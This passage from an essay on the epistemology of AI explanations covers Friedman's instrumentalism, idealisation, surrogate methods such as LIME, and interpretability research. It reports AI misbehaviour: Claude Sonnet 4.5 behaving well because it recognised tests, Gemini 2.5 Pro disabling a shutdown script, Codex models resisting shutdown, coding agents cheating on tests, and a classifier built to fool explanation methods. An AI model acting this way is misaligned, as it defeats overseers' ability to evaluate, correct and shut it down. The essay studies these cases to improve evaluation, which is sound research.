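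A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher gives two stories about an agent a 40% chance each and reserves 20% for stories that nobody has thought of. An experiment rules out one of the two, and its result is exactly what the other story and the unknown ones would lead us to expect. The surviving story's probability rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

A researcher who forgot about the unknown stories would put it at 100%. The 20% is a guess, but the history is a reason not to set it close to zero. Méloux and colleagues did not have to guess because their networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered, which nobody can do for a large language model.

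### Friedman on unrealistic assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman applied a similar view to human behaviour in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". Economists assumed that firms maximise their profits, and critics objected that real businesspeople do not calculate the costs and revenues this would require. Friedman replied that the objection was irrelevant because the only test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions are accurate enough for the phenomena it is meant to cover.

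His first example is the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum,

s = ½gt²

where t is the time in seconds and g is about 32 feet per second per second. It gives 64 feet after two seconds, which is nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, although the air there presses on the ball at about 15 pounds per square inch. It is badly wrong for a feather under the same pressure. It is also noticeably wrong for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the air pressure is much closer to zero. Friedman concludes that nobody can tell whether 15 pounds is "close enough" to a vacuum by looking at the assumption. They have to see where the formula works.

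He also imagines predicting where leaves will grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf calculates how to get the most sunlight. Leaves don't calculate anything, but they grow more densely where there is more sun, so the prediction is often right. An expert billiard player likewise plays as if he knew the equations of motion. Firms that fail to make profits tend to go out of business, so the survivors behave roughly as if they were maximising profits, whatever their managers think they are doing.

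"The agent acts as if it were maximising its test score" is a hypothesis of the same kind. Reinforcement learning takes the place of competition between firms, since it makes behaviour that scored well more likely. This selection gives us reason to expect score-maximising behaviour in situations like those in training, but much less reason to expect it elsewhere.

Friedman claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important hypothesis explains much by little and so has to leave out most of the circumstances. But leaving things out is abstraction, and an abstract account can be entirely true, so his argument gives no reason to prefer false assumptions.

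Herbert Simon, another economist, objected in 1963 that nobody had directly checked whether firms set the prices that maximise their profits, because an observer would find those prices as hard to work out as the firm did. It was much easier to check whether businesspeople could make the necessary calculations, and most of the evidence showed that they couldn't. Friedman was therefore defending the theory by its claim about prices, which was the hardest part to test. Friedman's position is stronger for some AI systems, because a developer who wrote the scoring procedure can often work out which action would score highest and compare it with what the agent did.

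### Three kinds of unrealistic assumption

The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, traces Friedman's claim to a failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption, any of which could be stated as "There is no air resistance."

As a negligibility assumption, the assumption of no air resistance means that air resistance has too little effect on the fall to matter. This is true of a ball dropped from a roof, even though there is air, so the assumption is not unrealistic in the way Friedman's critics supposed. Air resistance does matter when a feather falls, so in that case both the assumption and the prediction are false.

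If "there is no air resistance" is a domain assumption, the theory applies only where there is no air resistance. A feather's slow fall through air then doesn't refute the theory, because the theory doesn't cover that case. But the more unrealistic a domain assumption is, the fewer real cases the theory covers and the less significant the theory becomes, which is the opposite of what Friedman claimed.

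A heuristic assumption is a step in working out a more complicated theory. A physicist might first calculate an object's fall in a vacuum and then add air resistance. The first calculation is wrong for a feather, but that doesn't matter as long as nobody mistakes it for the final prediction.

A causal story about AI can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, a researcher might assume that a coding agent always finds the highest-scoring action.

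| Kind of assumption | What the researcher means | What follows if the agent often misses the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | The agent's mistakes make little difference to how often it cheats | The assumption may be false, and the predicted rate of cheating may be wrong |
| Domain | The story is only about tasks on which the agent finds the best action | The story covers few tasks |
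| Heuristic | It is useful to work out what a perfect agent would do before allowing for mistakes | The researcher still has to allow for the mistakes |

Researchers who do not specify which kind of assumption they are making can protect a story after its prediction fails by reinterpreting the assumption. For example, they can start treating a negligibility assumption as a domain assumption without saying so, which saves the story by reducing the range of cases it covers.

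### Why look under the bonnet?

Hausman accepts, for the sake of argument, that economists should care only about predicting a limited class of phenomena, and still finds a mistake in Friedman's reasoning. He reconstructs it in three steps:

1. A good hypothesis makes accurate predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain.
2. So the only test of a hypothesis is whether it makes accurate predictions about those phenomena.
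3. So it is irrelevant whether its assumptions are realistic.

The second step does not follow from the first. A used car is good if it is safe, economical and comfortable to drive, but a test drive is not the only way to judge that. The buyer wants to know how the car will perform over years, and a test drive covers only a few miles. A mechanic who looks under the bonnet may find a worn part that has not caused trouble yet. If the buyer could test all of the car's future performance, there would be no point in looking under the bonnet.

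When we use a theory, we are in the same position as the buyer, since we need theories most when we don't already know whether their predictions are right. Hausman thinks inspecting a theory's assumptions is especially important when people extend it to new circumstances or have to repair it after a failure. The Lucas critique in economics describes a related problem, where a pattern in past data breaks down once a government bases a policy on it.

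*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning (2020)* applies the argument to statistical models. A polynomial regression and a model built from decision trees might fit the same data equally well, but the polynomial's predictions can grow towards infinity far outside the range of the data. Someone who knows how each model works can anticipate this without first seeing the model fail.

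Hausman states several limits to the argument. Some faults matter little, such as a broken air-conditioner in a car in Alaska. A long record of good performance also makes inspection less urgent. But AI systems often have short records, because developers replace them quickly and users give them new kinds of work. Even a large set of tests may be a poor guide to how a system will behave on other tasks, since o3's rate of cheating varied widely between METR's collections of tasks.

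Hausman's argument shows that even someone who cares only about prediction has a practical reason to find out which parts of a story are false and whether those parts are likely to matter, though it does not show that an explanation must be true.

### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

The nearest thing to instrumentalism in AI research is a change of direction that a team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of future, more powerful AI, and measures its progress by results on "proxy tasks", which researchers can test on current models and which stand in for goals they can't yet test. For example, finding an aim that other researchers have deliberately trained into a current model might stand in for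 detecting hidden aims in future systems.

The team says it made the change because newer models show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising that they are being tested, and because progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, and when researchers disable one part, others may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

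The team also learned from its work on sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept people can understand. The team measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activations, but improving that score taught it little about whether the method was useful. When it turned to practical tasks, it predicted that classifiers based on the features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

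The team's main example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. They understood little about how the model recognised tests, but enough to see that the original result was misleading.

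Another example is the team's own investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a series of maths problems. The team read the model's chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority, although an observer might have concluded that it was trying to preserve itself. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

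### How far is this instrumentalism?

The Google DeepMind team is instrumentalist about methods. It proposes judging even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks, and recommends trying the simplest methods first, including just reading the chain of thought.

The team is not instrumentalist about the networks themselves. It wanted to know why Gemini disabled the script, and it tested its answer with an intervention, whereas Duhem did not want physical theories to explain anything. The team doesn't deny that there is a mechanism to find or rule out that someone will eventually reverse-engineer a large network. Nanda describes the aim as finding insights that are both true and useful.

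The approach also differs from Friedman's in its aim. Friedman was content if a hypothesis worked for the phenomena it was designed to cover, but the team cares about proxy tasks mainly because it hopes that what works on them will work on future models. Hausman recommends examining a theory's assumptions when extending it to new circumstances in this way.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

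Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Google DeepMind acknowledges that it applies to proxy tasks. For instance, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

Some of this happens even without any cheating. Suppose that a method's score on a proxy task is

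P = G + E

where G is how well it serves the real goal and E is how well it happens to suit the quirks of the task. If G and E are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, with averages of zero, then the expected value of G for a method that scores P is P/2. A method that scores 4 points above average is likely to be only about 2 points better at what matters. As researchers try more methods, the best score rises, and so does the amount by which it overstates the real improvement. If they find a way to raise E alone, the score can rise with no improvement at all.

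The team recommends repeatedly asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, testing methods on different data, and replacing the proxy when it stops being informative. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, it says researchers should try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and then observe its behaviour, and warns against searching for whatever change to the activations produces the most misbehaviour. This is sensible, but someone still has to notice that the proxy has failed. Anthropic's tests for misalignment were also a proxy, and a perfect score was the first sign of a problem.

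*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers cannot pursue both understanding and measurable results, because pursuing results crowds out understanding. Its example is tools that describe a model's activations in words. These tools can describe thoughts that the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to the description. The essay concludes that researchers should commit to one of the two aims.

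The options can overlap, because predicting the effect of a prompt change can itself be a proxy task, and in the Gemini case the successful prediction was also the evidence for the explanation. But the worry about priorities is reasonable. Google DeepMind reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for checking results at the end but is wary of focusing on them too early.

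### Does success show why a method works?

The interpretation of the Sonnet 4.5 result also depends on why the subtraction worked. If the model misbehaved more because it no longer thought it was being tested, the 8% reflects misbehaviour that the tests had hidden. But the subtracted pattern might also have contained something related to good behaviour, and removing that would have caused some of the misbehaviour directly. The team does not think this happened, but it considers ruling out such side effects a central difficulty. It also mentions that several other patterns stopped the model from talking about being tested without making it resort to blackmail. Stopping such remarks was therefore not enough to show which pattern, if any, had removed the awareness itself.

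In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise this kind of problem as a general objection to the pragmatic approach. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. Researchers who want their results to carry over therefore need causal evidence, whether or not they set out to find it.

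Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. This does not show that the model uses them to decide.
- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. This does not show that they are the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.
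- Counterfactual: on a particular occasion when the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse. Testing this requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

Steering experiments provide evidence at the level of intervention. If h stands for the activations, v for a steering pattern and α for its strength, they show that

P(Y | do(h = h + αv))

changes with α, where Y is the behaviour. In the terms that Joshi and colleagues use, this makes v a handle for controlling the behaviour. It doesn't show that the network itself uses v to represent honesty, fear or an awareness of tests. A pattern could combine several concepts, or have its effect by a route that the network would not normally use. Evidence that the pattern has the same effect on new kinds of data, and does not affect unrelated behaviour, would make the stronger claim more plausible.

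Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the internals of models. About half could be read as going beyond what the paper's methods had established. This was a pilot study, and they judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely. They attribute the result to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

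A pragmatist could reply that Joshi and colleagues ask for too much. They want researchers to show that their data and assumptions leave only one answer to the question, apart from differences that don't matter. One way to do this is to train on data in which the relevant concepts vary separately. If a text's tone always changes with its topic, for example, no method can separate the two from that data alone. For a concept as vague as awareness of being tested, it may be hard to know whether the data meet this condition. Testing the method on a new model may be easier and more convincing.

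But new models are not always available when the decision has to be made. The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks require different amounts of causal detail. To classify inputs into two groups, researchers may only need a representation that keeps the groups separable, even if its individual dimensions mean nothing. To steer a model, they need to find the set of dimensions that carries the concept. To change one stored fact without disturbing others, they need to identify the individual element that holds it.

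## The idealisation view that false assumptions can help explain

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas:

PV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas in moles and R is a constant. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. Both assumptions are false for every real gas, yet the law seems to explain why the pressure in a car tyre rises on a hot day. On the idealisation view, the law does explain this, partly because of its false assumptions.

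### Where a false assumption works

The van der Waals equation drops both assumptions. For one mole of gas, it gives

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

where b allows for the space the molecules take up and a for their attraction. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.043 litres and a is about 3.64 in matching units. The equation is itself an approximation, but it holds over a wider range of conditions than the ideal gas law. At 300 K, which is a warm room, the two compare as follows:

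| Volume of one mole | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal gas law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.014 bar | 1.010 bar | 0.4% |
| 10 litres | 2.49 bar | 2.47 bar | 1% |
| 2 litres | 12.5 bar | 11.8 bar | 5% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

A false assumption has a domain, the range of conditions where it causes little error in the answers people want. The domain depends on how accurate those answers need to be. Someone who can tolerate an error of 1% can use the ideal gas law down to a volume of about 10 litres, and someone who can tolerate 6% can use it down to 2 litres.

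A prediction can be accurate because the errors from its false assumptions cancel, so accuracy does not show that every assumption is harmless. At 0.5 litres and 1,000 K, the ideal gas law gives a pressure within 1% of the van der Waals value, even though it ignores the molecules' volume and their attraction. Allowing for the volume raises the pressure by about 15.5 bar, and allowing for the attraction lowers it by about 14.6 bar, so each assumption alone causes an error of about 9%.

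### How a falsehood might explain

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks that an idealisation shows which factors make no difference to an event. To explain the event, we start with a detailed causal account and remove details as long as the rest still entails the event. The factors that remain are the difference-makers. We can then give an irrelevant factor an obviously false value, such as zero, to signal that it doesn't matter. For a gas at 24.6 litres, the assumption that molecules don't attract each other signals that attraction hardly affects the pressure. The assumption is no longer a good idealisation at 0.5 litres, because attraction does affect the pressure at that volume.

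The philosopher Angela Potochnik allows idealisations to distort factors that do matter. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, recounts her example of vampire bats, which must feed every night and often give blood to bats that have failed to find any. To explain how natural selection could favour such generosity, biologists use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to help but both do better if both help than if neither does. In the long run, bats that help those who help them do well, so the behaviour spreads.

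The model assumes that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. Together, these assumptions make a trait's success correspond perfectly to how common it becomes. In real populations, sexual reproduction and chance disturb that relationship, so the model leaves out real causes. Potochnik thinks the model works because leaving out these causes lets us see one causal pattern, which is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how an outcome responds to interventions.

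Catherine Elgin calls helpful departures from the truth "felicitous falsehoods". On her account, a false model can give understanding if it draws attention to a feature it shares with the real thing and people can use that information. The London Underground map, which Sullivan (2024) uses in *SIDEs* to introduce idealisation, is an example. It straightens the tunnels and changes their layout, but passengers can still see where to change trains.

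These accounts give different readings of the claim that a coding agent maximises its score perfectly. Strevens would take the claim to indicate that the agent's mistakes make no difference to whether it cheats. This is doubtful, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that some models could not get far enough into harder tasks to cheat. On Potochnik's more plausible reading, the mistakes matter, but ignoring them makes it easier to see how the scoring procedure influences the agent.

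### Do the true parts do all the work?

Sullivan argued in 2019, with the philosopher Kareem Khalifa, that the false parts of a model are merely convenient and that only the true parts contribute to understanding. The ideal gas law is a good case for them, because physicists can reach its main lesson without the false assumptions. They can write the behaviour of one mole of gas as a series,

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

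in which each further term takes more account of how the molecules interact. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the van der Waals equation puts B at about −0.103 litres. The second term is therefore about −0.004 at 24.6 litres but about −0.21 at 0.5 litres. This shows that interactions hardly matter in the first case, which is a true claim, and nobody had to pretend that the molecules don't interact.

In her 2024 paper, Sullivan still regards the ideal gas law as a successful idealisation, because it separates what matters from what doesn't more clearly than the full series. The bat model is harder to replace, because nobody has a complete account of bat evolution from which to derive its lesson. But it also supports the true claim that returning favours tends to spread when success affects how many offspring an animal has.

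The dispute matters for factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true. If only the true parts of an idealised model explain anything, a realist can keep the requirement and treat the model as a source of true claims. If Potochnik and Elgin are right, the requirement is too strict.

Which view we accept also affects who has an explanation. A physicist can say which claims to take from the ideal gas law and where they hold, but someone who knows only a simplified story about an AI system often can't do the same for that story. On the view that only true parts explain, that person doesn't have an explanation yet, but on Elgin's view they may already have one if the story helps them anticipate and influence what the system does. The first view is safer in practice because it requires people to state a claim that someone can check.

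### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

The most deliberate idealisations in AI are surrogate models, simple models that researchers build to imitate complex ones. A well-known method for building them is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced to explain single predictions. It needs no access to the inside of the complex model and works in four steps:

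1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting some of the words in a text.
2. Run the complex model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs.

If f is the complex model, g the simple one and π(z) the weight of copy z, LIME looks for the g that minimises

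Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, the penalty limits how many features the explanation can mention.

For example, suppose that a monitor reads a coding agent's transcripts and estimates the probability that the agent cheated. One transcript contains the phrases "changed the expected value" and "all tests pass". The monitor gives a high score only when it sees both phrases. Suppose also that each deleted phrase halves a copy's weight. The best-fitting weighted sum is then

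g = −0.35 + 0.6z₁ + 0.6z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are 1 if the corresponding phrase is present and 0 if it isn't.

| Phrases left in | Monitor's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 1 | 85% |
| First only | 5% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Second only | 5% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Neither | 5% | 0.25 | −35% |

The user sees only that each phrase contributed 0.6. Both phrases mattered, but their contributions are not additive. Someone who took the sum literally would expect a score of 25% after deleting one phrase, but the monitor's score is 5%. The surrogate even gives a negative probability when neither phrase is present.

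The contribution of 0.6 also depends on the weights. Each contribution would be 0.45 if deleting a phrase didn't reduce a copy's weight, and about 0.82 if each deletion cut the weight to a tenth.

Even so, such explanations can reveal real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages, which it had not seen in training. LIME showed that one of the classifier's predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Anyone who saw this would expect the classifier to do badly on messages from other sources.

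Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", explanations that work by hiding patches of the image cannot show that the colour was responsible. And if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the original input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well.

### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, we could use it instead, so a surrogate worth having alongside the original must sometimes disagree with it. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people can't trust an explanation if they can't tell whether it is correct.

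Rudin's argument about trust is weaker when people know where the errors are. The ideal gas law is wrong under many conditions, but engineers know to avoid it at high pressure. Users of a surrogate often don't know where it is wrong, so the argument applies to them.

Her more serious objection is that a surrogate can predict a program's outputs well while using different information. Courts in the United States have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate a program that does not. Rudin thinks that this may have happened with COMPAS, although its owners keep the program secret.

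Observing a variable is different from setting it. If race only stands in for other inputs, changing a person's recorded race while keeping everything else fixed will not change the score. A surrogate could agree with the program about every real defendant and still get the result of this intervention wrong.

Others have described surrogate explanations as rationalisations, meaning plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Where such a model exists, there is little reason to approximate a more complicated one, but nobody has yet found a short list of rules that can write software as a coding agent does.

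### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the original model and sometimes disagree with it. He argues that this doesn't stop them from providing significant understanding, because the ideal gas law provides it despite similar mismatches with real gases. On the account he adopts, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. He presents this as one way of understanding something and allows that there may be others.

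He finds three benefits of scientific idealisation in LIME. It simplifies the model's behaviour to a short weighted sum that a person can work through. It marks some features as unimportant by setting their contribution to zero. It also focuses on small changes to the input, which are often what people want to know about. For example, a person refused a loan will usually learn more from the effect of a slightly higher income than from the effect of a completely different financial history.

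The second comparison is the weakest. Physicists set molecular attraction to zero because they have independent reasons to think it negligible under the conditions they are studying. LIME gives a feature zero weight when the fitting procedure leaves it out, even if nobody has checked whether the feature matters. A reader also can't tell whether the zero means that the feature has little influence or results from the limit on the number of features.

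Fleisher wants evidence that a surrogate predicts well before treating its falsehoods as idealisations, because a simple model can also be mistaken. He requires more truth when an explanation is meant to justify a decision. If a bank tells someone that it refused a loan because their income was too low, their income must really have been the reason.

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends surrogates that describe a model's behaviour as a whole, whereas LIME describes it near one input. He compares these surrogates, which are short rule lists and small decision trees, with the toy models that scientists use to introduce a subject. He prefers them partly because local methods can give very different explanations for nearly identical inputs.

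A toy surrogate also differs from a scientific toy model in what it represents. Toy and detailed models of a gas both represent the gas, but a toy surrogate represents another model, which may have learned only useful correlations. Páez concludes that surrogates are tools and do not represent their targets by resembling them. He thinks how much understanding they give depends on what people can do with them.

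The quality of a surrogate therefore depends partly on its users. A decision tree with five branches may help a doctor, while one with five hundred may not, and Páez says that only studies of real users can show when a tree becomes too large. Such studies would not be enough, because people might find a small tree easy to use and still learn something false from it. Decision trees can also change completely if the training data change slightly, so two equally simple trees may give different explanations of the same model.

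### Separating idealisation from deception

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that being false is not enough to discredit a surrogate, but she thinks his argument is incomplete. He shows that methods like LIME aim at a respectable kind of idealisation, but not that they achieve it. Her example is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. This unfairly shifted the blame to farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

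Her framework, SIDEs (short for "separating idealisations from deceptive explanations"), asks four things about an explanation method:

- What is it for, and is that purpose right for the setting?
- What kind of idealisation does it use, and what justifies this?
- Which standards should that kind of idealisation meet, and does the method pass a test of them?
- Do the people who receive the explanations understand their limits?

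The third question is the most demanding. If LIME idealises as Strevens describes, it should distort only what makes no difference. Sullivan suggests several ways to test this. In the strictest, the surrogate e must give the same output as the original model b for every input x:

b(x) = e(x) for all x

This is the standard that Rudin says no useful surrogate can meet. It is also not quite the right one, since a surrogate can match every output while using the wrong features. The second test therefore looks at the features themselves. If the surrogate implies that a set of features I makes no difference to a decision about X, then removing any part Y of that set should leave the decision unchanged:

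b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y in I

In the monitor example, LIME fails the first test because its scores differ from the monitor's in every row of the table. It could still pass the second test by correctly identifying what didn't matter. It would do so if it gave all the other phrases a contribution of zero and deleting any combination of them left the monitor's score at 95%.

Either test can also be relaxed so that a method only has to pass with a chosen minimum probability. Sullivan thinks this may be enough for a developer looking for faults, but not for a person who wants to know the actual reason for a decision about them.

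She concludes that LIME and SHAP, a similar method that borrows from game theory, both risk failing as idealisations. In one comparison she cites, the best feature-based method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. She knew of no experiment that carried out the second test.

She also separates questions about a model from questions about the world. In 2015, for example, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a system trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. Doctors had sent such patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is a true explanation of the system's output, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma could send home patients who needed urgent treatment.

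### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had run into this problem. They were concerned when methods chose different features, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against a decision, but not when methods only put different numbers on a feature's importance. One data scientist described a loan refusal that a past bankruptcy had made more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

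Krishna and colleagues measure one form of disagreement by comparing the k most important features that each method lists:

agreement = (number of features on both lists) / k

Two lists of five features that share three have an agreement of 0.6. Disagreement was common across four datasets and six methods. Twenty-four data scientists then saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

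Some disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose that the monitor gives a score of 95% when *either* phrase is present and 5% when neither is. Deleting one phrase at a time doesn't change the score, so a method based on single deletions would give each phrase a contribution of 0. With the same weights as before, LIME gives each phrase 0.3. SHAP gives each phrase 0.45, because it averages over the orders in which the phrases could be added. All three results follow correctly from the same behaviour, but a user who doesn't know what each method measures could easily draw a false conclusion.

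Disagreement can also come from the settings of a single method. Suppose we explain the curve f(x) = x³ − x at x = 0 by fitting a straight line to evenly spread points around that point. The line has a gradient of −0.4 if the points lie between −1 and 1, but 1.4 if they lie between −2 and 2. A user would conclude from the first line that raising x lowers the output, and from the second that it increases the output. The first conclusion is right for very small changes, so the user needs to know how large a change the explanation covers.

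Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on methods, including SHAP, that meet two conditions. Their contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and they explain a sum of two models by adding the two explanations. For many kinds of model, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model will behave. This doesn't mean that it always does so badly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than a complex explanation method.

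That advice relies on an advantage that most scientists lack. A biologist can't rerun evolution with an infinite population of bats, but someone with access to an AI model can usually change an input and run it again. Fleisher says we should judge surrogates by the standards we apply to scientific models. But surrogates' predictions are often much easier to check, so it seems reasonable to hold surrogates to a higher standard.

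### Manipulation and severe tests

Developers can also design a model so that explanation methods give misleading results. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with a classifier that discriminated by race when predicting re-arrest. The explanation methods LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, which often look different from real cases. The classifier detected the altered inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations did not reveal that its decisions about real people were based on race.

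Fleisher regards disagreement and manipulation as problems with current methods that further research may solve. He is right that neither shows that surrogates are bound to fail. But a method's success on models built honestly is only weak evidence that it will work on a model whose developer wants to hide something.

One remedy comes from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. She holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning it would probably have revealed the error if the claim were false. Common explanation tools do little to meet this standard because they usually list important features without estimating how often such lists are wrong or how far from the original input they remain accurate.

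Sullivan's second test can be severe or almost worthless depending on how someone runs it. Suppose that a transcript has 50 phrases, the monitor's high score depends on two of them, and a surrogate says that 45 make no difference. If someone had simply picked 45 phrases at random, deleting one of them would still leave the score unchanged 96% of the time. Passing that test therefore tells us very little. But deleting all 45 would leave the score unchanged only if both of the important phrases were among the five that remained, and the chance of that is

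(5/50) × (4/49) ≈ 0.8%

A surrogate that passes this test has almost certainly done better than chance. A failure would be harder to interpret, because five isolated phrases do not look like a normal transcript, and the monitor may react to that difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that people can accept idealised explanations and still demand strict tests. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a careless statistical analysis found signs of mental activity in a dead fish. The paper treats explanations as models that help people predict and control a system, and cites Potochnik in support. But it also compares the state of interpretability to the crisis in psychology, where many published findings turned out to be false positives, and calls for similar reforms.

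### Attribution graphs and their error terms

LIME imitates a model from the outside. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which apply the same idea to the inside of a language model. Researchers replace the parts of the network that are hardest to interpret with a simpler component, trained to imitate those parts' output using features that people can often recognise. The result is called a replacement model. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which features influenced which others and how these led to the next word.

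The replacement is imperfect, so the graph also contains error terms. If m is the output of an original part and m̂ is the imitation's output, the error is

e = m − m̂

Adding e back makes the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt. The researchers also hold the network's attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on some words in the prompt and ignored others.

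The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it is not evidence that the graph is right. Anthropic reported that without the error terms, the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's only about half the time. A more informative check is to strengthen or suppress a feature in the original network and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic did this for many of the mechanisms it described, including one for adding two numbers.

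An error term shows how much the idealisation leaves out. If most of the influence on the output passes through error terms, the omitted parts made a difference, and Strevens would not count the graph as a successful idealisation. But the error terms don't explain anything themselves. In the van der Waals equation, a and b stand for physical properties and can be used at other volumes and temperatures. Researchers have to calculate the error term e afresh for each prompt, and they can't use it to predict anything about the next one.

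Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples mostly come from these successes, so they are a poor guide to how well the method works on a random prompt.

Judging such results still depends heavily on the people who produce them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. It adds that the field does not yet have a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Another team could therefore find more or fewer of the same graphs satisfying.

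## The interpretationist view that beliefs and goals are what predicts behaviour

Like instrumentalists, interpretationists judge a psychological story by how well it predicts behaviour. But they hold that if the story predicts well enough, the system really has the beliefs and desires ascribed to it, whatever the network is like inside.

### Three ways to predict a system

The best-known version of the view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a system will do.

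- In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's make-up. A cook who foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner is doing this.
- In the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
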